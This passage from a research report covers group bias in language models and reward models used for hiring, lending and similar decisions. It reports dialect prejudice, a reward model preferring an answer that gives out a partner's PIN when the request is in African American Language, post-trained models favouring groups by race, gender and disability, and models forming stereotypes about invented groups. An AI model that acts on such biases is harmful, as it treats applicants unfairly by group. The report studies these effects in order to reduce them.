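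The researchers tested twelve models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They also asked the models to decide imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American Language and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American Language and 22.8% when it was in standard English. These results show that dialect can affect a decision, but they don't predict the error rate of any real system because no court works like this.

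To study the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3, trained without it, and GPT-3.5, trained with it. The table shows how favourable each model's five strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt only quotes the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

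The improvement in the top row is large and statistically significant, while the small change in the bottom row could be due to chance. GPT-3.5's strongest associations included "brilliant" and "passionate" when a prompt mentioned African Americans, but "lazy" and "aggressive" when the prompt only quoted African American English.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers and raters recognise open racism and remove it, but don't notice prejudice against a dialect. This is plausible, since raters can only discourage what they notice. But the comparison covers just one pair of models, which may differ in other ways, and both are now old.

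### Later tests of dialect

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did the training themselves, which avoided the problem of comparing two commercial products. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model without post-training, and used a public collection of human judgements about which answers were more helpful or less harmful. They tried reinforcement learning with a reward model and two methods that adjusted the language model directly from those judgements.

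None of the methods changed the dialect associations much, though associations with explicitly named races changed more easily. Training for longer, using other collections of judgements and starting from a Mistral model made little difference. Feedback training had even less effect if the model had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to copy example answers. With one method, the average shift in the associations between traits and dialect fell from 0.18 to 0.05. This is discouraging because developers usually do supervised fine-tuning first.

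However, the judgements in this experiment were about general helpfulness and harm, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The experiment suggests that general training of this kind leaves dialect prejudice in place, but it doesn't show that feedback aimed at dialect would fail.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tried to correct the prejudice directly. They first had three post-trained models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models generally rated the standard English versions better, and the gap was wider when a model saw both versions at once. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference between the ratings grew by 52% on average, though some other versions of Llama did not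 show the same widening. This matters for hiring, where a model may have to rank applicants against each other.

Telling the models each tweet's dialect widened the side-by-side gap further for two of the three. This fits poorly with the idea that training has removed open prejudice and left only the hidden kind. But naming a dialect is different from naming a race, and raters may have been less alert to it.

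The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard English one. This was supervised training, but it had the same aim as the matched rewards in the previous section. The gap narrowed for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but widened for eight of the twelve when it rated them side by side. An employer that retrains a model on single applications therefore can't assume that the model's rankings have become fairer.

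All these studies used tweets, which contain far more dialect than most résumés. The risk is probably greater for transcribed interviews and applicants' typed chat answers than for résumés.

### Bias in the reward models

Feedback training could also add bias if the reward model is biased. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language and checked whether the reward models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for every model, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

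Some of the errors were serious. When a user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the PIN. When the same request and answers were in African American Language, it scored the answer that gave the PIN higher.

The reward models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred African American Language and two showed no significant preference. Perhaps the software's translations read unnaturally and the reward models penalised that. The texts written by people are also an imperfect test, because most were social media posts with no prompt, and reward models normally score answers to prompts.

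One reason for the lower accuracy may be that the models were trained on little text in the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American Language makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Mire and colleagues found that it is also scarce in human preference datasets.

Reward models may also reflect some people's opinions better than others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score each possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population of respondents, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

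The order of the groups was similar for most of the reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matches. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective did not solve the problem.

Comparisons between reward models are less reliable than comparisons between groups, because the percentages depend on the scale of each model's scores. If two answers score 2 and 1, the conversion gives them 73% and 27%. A model whose scores were all twice as large would rank the answers the same way, but the percentages would be 88% and 12%.

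A reward model can also appear neutral because its biases cancel out. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave reward models pairs of sentences, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it. The table converts their results for one leading model, Skywork-8B, into percentages. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Preferred the sentence that contradicted it |
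|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

Skywork-8B's overall score makes it look nearly unbiased, but it favours stereotypes about gender and profession and leans against those about race and religion. The religion figure could be chance, since it is based on only 78 pairs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite.

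Two tests of gender bias often gave conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns, but it favoured gender stereotypes more than the other four models the researchers studied closely. A developer who ran only the pronoun test would have thought the model safe to use.

These three studies show that the feedback can be biased, but none of them measured the decisions of a language model trained on the rewards. A reward model scores answers rather than applicants, so one that prefers standard English may teach a language model to write that way without teaching it to reject people who don't. Demir and colleagues did test a language model after reward training and found that it had become less even-handed.

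### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the largest study of how post-training affects hiring decisions. It covers 29 models and 177 occupations that account for nearly half of American employment. Twenty of the models were post-trained, and the other nine were base models, trained only on general text.

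The researchers used public labour-market data to create 100 candidates for each occupation, who differed in education, experience, grades and skills. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled. A section near the top stated these traits outright. The researchers gave each model the job requirements and two résumés from different candidates, and the model had to choose one. Each model made 70,800 choices.

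Because the two candidates also differed in their qualifications, the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{choose } i)}{\Pr(\text{choose } j)} = \sum_d \beta_d\,(d_i - d_j) + \sum_k \delta_k\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})$$

Here $d$ is a trait such as being female, $x_k$ is a qualification, and $\beta_d$ and $\delta_k$ are the weights the model gives them. The full version also accounts for which résumé came first.

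Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. With a gender gap of that size, a woman competing against an equally qualified man would be chosen about 53% of the time. All 20 post-trained models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates while others favoured candidates without disabilities.

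The advantage for women is worth less than three months of work experience. Wang and colleagues compare it to about a year of extra education, which makes it sound large because the models gave education much less weight than experience.

The researchers compared ten post-trained models with their base versions to isolate the effect of post-training. The advantage for women rose by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, while the penalty for disability grew by 152%.

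### Whether post-training created the preferences

The base models chose almost at random and barely responded to qualifications either. Post-training increased the weight they gave every qualification by 235% to 352%, so some of the increase in the effects of race, gender and disability may come from models becoming better at using any information in a résumé.

One way to check is to measure each trait against education, using the regression weights from the ten pairs.

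| | Weight in base models | Weight after post-training | Worth in education, base models | Worth in education, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | +14 months | +16 months |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | +10 months | +12 months |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −19 months | −11 months |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | | |

Measured this way, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed, and the penalty for disability fell by almost half. The results depend somewhat on which qualification is used for comparison. Across the five in the study, the relative advantage grew by 10% to 48% for women and by 14% to 53% for Black candidates, while the relative penalty for disability shrank by 25% to 44%. The base models' weights are small and uncertain, so the smaller increases could be due to chance.

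The absolute effect still matters to applicants. When a woman and a man were otherwise evenly matched, the woman's chance of being chosen rose from 50.6% to 53.2%, regardless of how the weight of education changed. But judging by the relative figures, post-training seems mostly to have made the models act more consistently on slight preferences they already had, rather than teaching them a large new one.

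The study also can't show which part of post-training was responsible. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning as well as feedback training, and the researchers compared models only before and after the whole process. Testing copies of one model saved after each stage would help separate the effects.

Another limitation is that the study states the traits outright. Few applicants write their race on a résumé, and Hofmann and colleagues had already found that human feedback improved a model's output when race was explicit. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model could favour a candidate whose résumé says "Black" and still mark down one who speaks African American Language.

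### Comparison with human employers

Wang and colleagues compared the models with a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. The model figures are averages across the 20 post-trained models, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Candidate | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +4% | +13% |
| Black, compared with White | −32% | +9% |
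| Disabled, compared with not disabled | −41% | −6% |

The models reversed the racial gap, greatly reduced the penalty for disability and widened the small advantage for women. But the percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one. The human experiments also come from several countries. In the large experiment on major American companies described earlier, the contact rate was only about 9% lower for Black applicants, which makes the contrast between people and models much smaller, though the racial gap still runs in opposite directions.

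The models resembled human employers in how they responded to missing information. When a résumé listed no work experience, the post-trained models penalised disabled candidates more heavily. A disabled candidate would be chosen about 11% less often than an otherwise identical candidate if neither had experience, compared with 7% if both did. The advantage for women also shrank when experience was missing. An employer that hires mainly school leavers or graduates should therefore test the model on candidates without experience.

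### Why disability fares worse

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in 110,295 safety examples from the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully public training data. Mentions of disability were only slightly less common than mentions of race or gender, at 4.6% compared with 5.1% and 5.8%. But examples that discussed how people perceive or treat the group were 33% less common for disability than for race, and 22% less common than for gender. Examples that argued for the group's equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race, and 34% less common than for gender.

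The researchers also changed one trait in a résumé, such as "not disabled" to "disabled", and measured how far this moved the largest Olmo 3 model's internal calculations towards choosing that candidate. By the final stage of the calculation, post-training had shifted the effect in favour of women and Black candidates and slightly against disabled candidates.

The explanation fits these findings, but nobody has tested it by adding examples about disability and training the model again. The safety examples make up only about 5% of the dataset. The dataset is for supervised fine-tuning, so even if the explanation is right, the cause is the answers that the model learned to copy, not the rewards it received afterwards.

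Disability also raises the question of whether identical treatment is enough, which race and gender usually don't. Wang and colleagues point out that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, such as changes to equipment or working hours, and not just identical treatment. A model that gave disabled and non-disabled candidates equal scores would pass a test of identical treatment, but it could still reject someone for a career break caused by a disability.

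### The reversal since GPT-3.5

The claim that racial bias in language models has reversed since GPT-3.5 comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the paired-résumé study of fourteen models. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

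The study included only one model from 2023, so it can't show that models of that period generally favoured White applicants. Release date also doesn't fully explain the differences among the later models. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names most, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released four months later, showed no significant gap.

The paper suggests that models learn a preference for White names from general text, that post-training overcorrects it, and that better post-training then brings the gap back towards zero. The models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women, which would make sense if the same training caused both preferences.

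Other evidence weakens this explanation. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models with human feedback, so feedback training alone doesn't remove a preference for White names. The base models that Wang and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black candidates, so training on general text doesn't always produce a preference for White candidates. Those tests stated race outright, though, and names might produce different results. The content of the feedback probably matters more than whether a model received any.

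The reversal isn't universal either. In *FAIRE* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B gave lower scores to résumés altered to suggest Black or Asian applicants. It scored the unaltered résumés higher than those altered to suggest any racial group, so the alterations themselves may explain some of the drop. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Wang and colleagues found no such extra penalty for Black men. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated systems that use language models to retrieve suitable résumés. Some of these systems discriminated significantly, especially against Black men.

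Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and found that names had almost no effect, so the gaps may be closing, at least with simple prompts.

### Correction or new discrimination

People disagree about whether a model's preference for groups that employers have often rejected is a problem. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* argues that it is, because a screening tool should treat applicants equally whatever their race or sex. A White man who loses a job to an equally qualified applicant because of a model's preference has the same kind of complaint as a Black woman who loses one to human prejudice, and American discrimination law protects them both.

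If managers still favour White applicants elsewhere in the hiring process, a screening model that favours non-White applicants could be seen as a correction, because it could make the final result fairer. People who think the law should break down hierarchies between groups may consider that more important than identical treatment at each step.

Whether the two biases would cancel out depends on the employer. If a model draws up a shortlist and a manager makes the final choice, multiplying the two ratios gives a rough estimate of the combined effect. At large American companies, where human bias reduces Black applicants' chances by about 9%, the models' 9% preference would almost exactly offset it. If the manager's bias matched the average from the 169 experiments, Black applicants would still be about 26% less likely to succeed, disabled applicants would be about 45% less likely, and women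 would be about 18% more likely.

These figures suggest that the models' preferences are a poor correction for human bias. Women gain most from them, although human employers already slightly favored women. Disabled applicants, whom human employers penalize most, are penalized further by the models. No developer or employer appears to have chosen the size of these preferences to match a measured injustice. A general preference for a group also wouldn't single out the people earlier managers had wronged.

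A different defence is that the models may be drawing a reasonable inference, since someone who faced more obstacles may need more ability to earn the same record. Wang and colleagues found that models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates extra credit for the same general skills, which fits this idea. But drawing that inference still means judging individuals by their group, and the researchers could not tell whether it was accurate.

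Wang and colleagues note that human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of companies, so regulators can in principle deal with it one company at a time. That would be harder if many employers used models with similar preferences, which makes it more pressing to find out whether the preferences reward ability or only group membership. To do so, researchers would need to know how well the candidates did the job, but these candidates were fictitious.

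## Learning from the outcomes of decisions

Rewards based on raters, stereotype tests or matched files can change how a model decides, but they can't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan or done the job well. To learn that, an organisation has to accept some people it would normally reject and see how they do. Reinforcement learning can do this systematically, so it is the only kind of feedback training that can add information missing from the records.

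### How a system confirms its own errors

A lender that sees outcomes only for the people it accepts may never find out that it has underrated a group. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and has made only ten loans to people without a credit history. If 90% of such people would repay, there is a 7% chance that three or more of the ten defaulted. In that case, the lender would put their chance of repayment at 70% or less and stop lending to them, so it would get no more data that might raise its estimate. A lender that overrated the group would keep lending and learn from its losses.

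Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, call this pattern "censoring" and show how wrong labels can start it. In one of their examples, 70 of 100 people in a group would succeed, but the records wrongly list 28 of the 70 as failures. The records therefore show 42 successes and 58 failures, so a model trained on them predicts failure and rejects everyone in the group. Retraining doesn't help, because the system never accepts anyone else from the group and so gets no new outcomes to learn from.

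Such a system can look good on the usual accuracy checks. In a simulation, Chien and colleagues started a model on data that left out the successful members of a group making up 15% of the population. The model rejected the whole group in every later round. On the data it had collected, it scored 0.811 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model that had started with representative data. On the whole population, it scored 0.660, against 0.756 for the other model.

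Rejecting applicants because they have no credit history can also keep them from building one. Chien and colleagues say this problem affects about 26 million Americans.

In fraud detection, as Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, we know whether a transaction was fraudulent only if someone has checked it. Suppose 5% of people cheat in each of two groups of 1,000, and an agency checks 100 people from group A and 400 from group B at random. It will find about 5 cheats in A and 20 in B. If it then sends its inspectors wherever it has found the most cases, it will keep concentrating on B, even though checks find cheats at about the same rate in both groups.

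### A bonus for uncertainty

An ordinary scoring model ranks applicants by its best estimate of how they will do. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it ranks them by how well they might plausibly do. In a simple case, an employer has interviewed $n$ applicants of some kind and hired a share $\hat{p}$ of them. The score for the next such applicant is

$$\text{score} = \hat{p} + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

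The bonus shrinks as $n$ grows. The table compares a familiar kind of applicant with an unfamiliar one and shows two possible outcomes of 80 more interviews with the unfamiliar kind.

| Kind of applicant | Interviewed | Hired | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 400 | 100 | 25% | 4% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 4 | 20% | 18% | 38% |
| Unfamiliar, if the next 80 do badly | 100 | 15 | 15% | 7% | 22% |
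| Unfamiliar, if the next 80 do well | 100 | 30 | 30% | 9% | 39% |

An ordinary model would select the familiar kind of candidate for interview, because 25% is more than 20%, and the employer would learn nothing more about the unfamiliar kind. The upper-confidence-bound rule selects the unfamiliar kind, because 20 interviews are too few to rule out that they are better. If they do badly, their score drops below 29% and the rule goes back to selecting the familiar kind. If they do well, the employer has found good candidates whom the ordinary model would have missed.

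Real applicants differ in many ways at once, so the bonus has to measure how unusual a whole file is. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used

$$\text{score} = \hat{E}[Y \mid X] + 1.96\sqrt{(X-\bar{X})'\,V^{-1}(X-\bar{X})}$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the company would hire the applicant after an interview, $X$ is the list of facts in the file, $\bar{X}$ is the average file, and $V$ records how much those facts vary among the people whose outcomes the model has already seen. If the only fact were whether someone studied theatre, and 10 of 100 past interviewees had, the square root would be 0.30 for a theatre graduate and 0.03 for anyone else. With 100 theatre graduates among 1,000 interviewees, it would fall to 0.09 for a theatre graduate.

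### Exploration in hiring

Li and colleagues tested this rule on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. The company's recruiters had rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and about 90% of the interviews did not lead to a hire.

The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, one with the uncertainty bonus and one without. Each model then chose whom to interview from the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, picking as many people as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, the researchers retrained the models with any new outcomes available. The hiring yield is the share of interviewees the company hires.

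| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models chose much better than the recruiters by the company's own standard, and both chose more women. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The ordinary model more than halved their share of interviewees, while the exploring model more than doubled it.

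Exploration had a slightly lower yield than ordinary learning, as expected if it uses some interviews to learn about people. The difference had disappeared by the end of the period, although the monthly estimates are too noisy for firm conclusions about the trend.

The exploring model had access to applicants' race and gender, which raises the same legal problem as setting a different threshold for each group. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' level, and the yield fell only slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Because so many applicants were Asian, the model had given them lower bonuses when it had data on race. Without that data, their less common studies and jobs made them look more unusual.

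The researchers also tried an ordinary model with a quota that required its selections in each batch of 100 to match the make-up of the applicant pool. Its yield was about 10%. The places for Black and Hispanic applicants can't account for most of that drop. Even if none of those places, 13% of the total, had led to a hire, the yield would have fallen only from 32% to about 28%. The bigger problem was probably having to fill fixed places for every group in every small batch, so the result is weak evidence against more flexible quotas.

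### Estimating what happened to people nobody interviewed

The company never used either model, and many of the people the models chose had never had an interview. Li and colleagues therefore used three methods to estimate how those people would have done.

The first comparison covered only people the company had interviewed. Where the ordinary model and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed, the company had hired 17% to 20% of the ordinary model's choices and 5% to 8% of the other model's. The exploring model did similarly well. But this comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, and the recruiters may have been good at spotting clearly unsuitable applicants.

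The yields in the table come from inverse propensity weighting, which lets interviewed people stand in for similar people who got no interview. Suppose a model picks 20 economics graduates and 20 theatre graduates. Recruiters had interviewed 10 of the economics graduates and hired 3, so each interviewee counts as two people, which makes 6 expected hires. They had interviewed only 2 of the theatre graduates and hired 1, so each interviewee counts as ten people, which makes 10 expected hires. The estimated yield is 16 out of 40, or 40%. If that one theatre graduate had failed the interview, the estimate would have been 15%.

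The estimate can therefore depend heavily on a few unusual people. It also assumes that the theatre graduates who got interviews were no better than those who didn't, apart from differences recorded in the data. This is more plausible here than in most settings, because the recruiters never met applicants and saw little that the researchers didn't. But the recruiters could see which university an applicant had attended, while the researchers had only its rank.

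Li and colleagues tested the assumption by using the company's random assignment of applicants to résumé screeners, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If screeners were picking up on hidden signs of quality, the people chosen by strict screeners should have done better in interviews, but they did no better. Among people who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener, those with high scores from the exploring model were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

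This is good evidence about borderline applicants. It is weaker evidence about applicants almost any screener would have rejected, and an exploring model is especially likely to choose some of them.

The study also provides little evidence about learning, which is the main reason to explore. If the model picked 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed 5 of them, the researchers could add only those 5 outcomes to its training data. They found no sign that either model's estimates improved over the period. The extra Black and Hispanic interviewees therefore seem to come from the bonus itself, not from the model correcting estimates that were too low.

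Simulations showed more clearly how the models learned. In one, Black applicants became steadily better during 2018, until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring model learned this much sooner than the ordinary one, which rarely chose Black applicants and so had few outcomes to learn from. In another, a minority group's applicants became worse, and the exploring model sharply cut the number it chose, so exploration doesn't guarantee any group a lasting share of the places.

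### When the outcome is another biased decision

*Hiring as Exploration* rewarded its models when the company made someone an offer and the person accepted. The reward therefore reflected the company's own hiring decision, not how well the person did the job. Exploration could correct recruiters' mistakes in reading résumés, but not mistakes interviewers made afterwards.

Suppose 30% of interviewees in each of two groups deserve an offer, but interviewers turn down half of the deserving people in group B. The model will learn that interviews lead to a hire 30% of the time for group A and 15% for group B. After 1,000 interviews with each group, the exploration bonuses added to these rates have shrunk to two or three percentage points, so the scores are about 33% and 17%. If the model has no other information about the applicants, it will then stop choosing group B. More exploration wouldn't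 correct this, because it would only make the estimates of the biased hiring rates more precise.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' judgements and performance ratings may both be biased. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had ratings. Among them, people the models scored higher tended to have better ratings, while those recruiters preferred were rated no better than others and possibly worse. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small and includes only people who passed the interviews.

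### Trying out rejected applicants

In the worked example, the employer could expose the label bias by testing 60 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group. About 10 from group B would pass, and none from group A would. The employer could instead hire those 120 people on trial, which would also show how they do the job.

An uncertainty bonus might not have led the model to select these people. If the employer counts the managers' 600 rejections from group B as 600 observed failures, the model has plenty of data on such applicants and little uncertainty about them. Li and colleagues avoided this by training only on people the company had interviewed. They note that some developers instead treat everyone who got no interview as unsuitable, which confuses the recruiters' decision with the applicant's quality. The employer has to treat its past rejections as missing outcomes before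 it starts exploring.

Choosing at random also lets the employer generalise from the recruits to everyone it rejected, without the assumption Li and colleagues had to make about people who were never interviewed.

How the employer can use the result depends on the recruits' files. If most of the good recruits had career breaks and few of the others did, a retrained model could learn to stop penalising career breaks. If nothing in the files distinguishes the good recruits from the others, retraining won't help, and the employer will need a better way of assessing applicants, such as a work sample. As with any check of the labels, someone other than the original managers should judge the recruits.

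### Who bears the cost

About 110 of the 120 people hired in the trial would be unsuited to the job, and many would presumably lose it, perhaps after leaving another job to take it. Chien and colleagues warn that approving people at random may be unethical because it can leave them with insecure work, damaged credit or unnecessary medical tests.

Trial loans can hurt both the lender and the borrowers. The lender from the beginning of the report gains 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when one defaults. If it makes 100 trial loans to people with a 70% chance of repaying, on average it loses 50 units and 30 people end up with a default on their record. If the lender explores mostly in a group it knows little about, most of those defaults fall on that group, while the benefits go mainly to later applicants.

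An organisation can limit the harm from failed trials by making the trials smaller. In the exploration that Li and colleagues studied, an applicant risks only an unsuccessful interview, which is far less harmful than a failed job. A lender could start with small loans and an employer with short paid projects. It would also help to explain the arrangement to participants and keep failed trials off their records.

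Chien and colleagues also consider an alternative called recourse. The lender tells rejected applicants what they could change, guarantees approval if they do it, and learns from how they then perform. This works best when the change makes repayment more likely, as paying off other debts might. If it only makes the application look better, people can get approved without becoming more likely to repay. When nobody knows which features affect repayment, the researchers suggest combining recourse with some random approvals. Recourse can't help people who were rejected for something they can't change.

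### How equal treatment can widen a gap

A lender's decisions also partly shape its future applicants, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it.

The difference between two groups' average scores can grow even if the lender treats equally qualified people alike. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, of whom 700 in A and 300 in B would repay. The lender approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group and nobody else, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. If each repayment raises the borrower's score by one step, A gains 560 steps in total and B gains 240, so the difference between their average scores widens by about a third of a step in every round.

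Lending to more people in the disadvantaged group may not help them. Liu, Dean and colleagues showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) that common fairness rules don't generally improve a group's position over time, and can harm it in cases where a lender seeking only profit would not. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) notes that requiring equal selection rates is especially likely to cause such harm.

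Suppose 20 of group B's 100 members have a 90% chance of repaying, and the other 80 have a 30% chance. Each repayment raises a score by one step and each default lowers it by one.

| Loans to people with a 90% chance | Loans to people with a 30% chance | Expected change in B's total score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | +16 |
| 20 | 20 | +8 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | −8 |

A lender interested only in profit would make the 20 safe loans, and the group's scores would rise. A rule that forced it to approve 80 people would leave the group worse off, because so many would default.

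If the lender's data understate the group's ability to repay and the true figure is 70% rather than 30%, the last row becomes +40 and the same rule helps a great deal. Liu and colleagues also found that one natural form of measurement error widens the range of cases in which fairness rules do good. Whether a rule helps or harms can therefore depend on outcomes the lender hasn't observed.

According to *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Liu and colleagues suggest aiming directly to improve the disadvantaged group's scores. Their analysis assumes that the lender knows exactly how its decisions will affect people later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) drops that assumption and proposes an algorithm that learns the effects from data on applicants' later financial well-being. Such data are easier to complete than repayment records because rejected applicants also have savings and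 debts, but someone has to collect that information after they are rejected.

### Fairness measured only among accepted people

Several researchers have built reinforcement learning systems that try to keep groups equal over many rounds of decisions. Most of these systems assume that every applicant's true outcome eventually becomes known. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved that equality among the people a system accepts doesn't imply equality overall, so measuring fairness only among those people can miss inequality among all applicants.

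The shortcut cannot detect an equal opportunity gap, because every group's true positive rate is 100% among accepted people. In the worked example, the measured gap would be zero instead of 20 points, so a system trained to reduce it would have nothing to learn.

Another approach is to have a second model predict the missing outcomes and then measure fairness on the completed data. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how errors in those predictions distort the result. For the gap between the shares of each group that are qualified, the relation is

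$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_B\,\epsilon_B - r_A\,\epsilon_A)$$

where $r$ is the share of a group that the system rejects and $\epsilon$ is the average error in the predictions for those people. In the worked example, half of each group is qualified, so the true gap is zero. The system rejects 60% of B. If the second model predicts that none of them are qualified when a sixth of them are, then $\epsilon_B = -1/6$ and $r_B\,\epsilon_B = -0.10$. There is no error for A, so B appears to have 10 points fewer qualified people than A.

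The formula suggests making the measurement more reliable by improving the predictions and by rejecting fewer people from groups whose outcomes are hard to predict. The researchers' algorithm, SELLF, does both. It trains the second model on accepted people but gives more weight to those who resemble rejected ones. It penalises the decision policy when the measured gap exceeds half the permitted amount, which leaves room for prediction errors. It also penalises the policy when the people it rejects differ too much from anyone it has accepted, which pushes the policy to accept some applicants of every kind.

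The researchers tested SELLF in a simulated lending market. Each lender started with 1,000 units, and the figures are averages over the run.

| Method | True equal opportunity gap | Lender's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three existing methods, using accepted people's outcomes | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| An existing method, given everyone's true outcomes | 5 points | 1,157 |
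| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

The three existing methods did about as badly as a lender that ignored fairness, as the proof implies. SELLF nearly closed the gap, but its average gain over the starting 1,000 units was about 60% smaller than that of the lender that sought only profit.

It did less well in a simulated school admissions system, where the aim was to make the groups equally qualified over time. The gap was 12 points, compared with 15 for ordinary reward training and a target of 5. Admissions decisions had less influence there, because students' qualifications depended heavily on where they had started.

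SELLF also requires that every kind of person it might reject had some chance of acceptance earlier. A stricter version, which always refused applicants it would otherwise have accepted less than a quarter of the time, still kept the lending gap to 5 points. But each system trained on 500,000 simulated decisions, and no lender could let a program experiment on that many real people. The researchers say a version that can learn from past records has yet to be developed.

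### Stereotypes about invented groups

A language model can learn from outcomes without retraining if its prompt includes the results of its earlier decisions. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the effects of this learning by adapting a game that psychologists had already used in experiments with people.

The player advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents come from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens, one member of each group applies, and the player picks one and learns whether the choice succeeded. The jobs, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor, fall into four types. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

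The researchers measured how strongly each player sorted the groups into different types of job. If $p_{gj}$ is the share of group $g$'s jobs that are of type $j$, the stratification index is

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \text{average over groups of } \Big(-\sum_{j} p_{gj}\log_2 p_{gj}\Big)$$

It is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four types, 1 if each group is split evenly between two types, and 2 if each group is confined to one.

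| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above 0 because 40 hires are too few to spread the groups evenly. The groups' jobs changed from one run to the next, so the models were mostly not repeating associations from their training data. When a Tufa happened to succeed as a doctor early on, the model became more likely to choose a Tufa for the next similar job. Nine choices in ten succeed, so the model rarely had a reason to try other groups. An uncertainty bonus would have given it a reason to try them.

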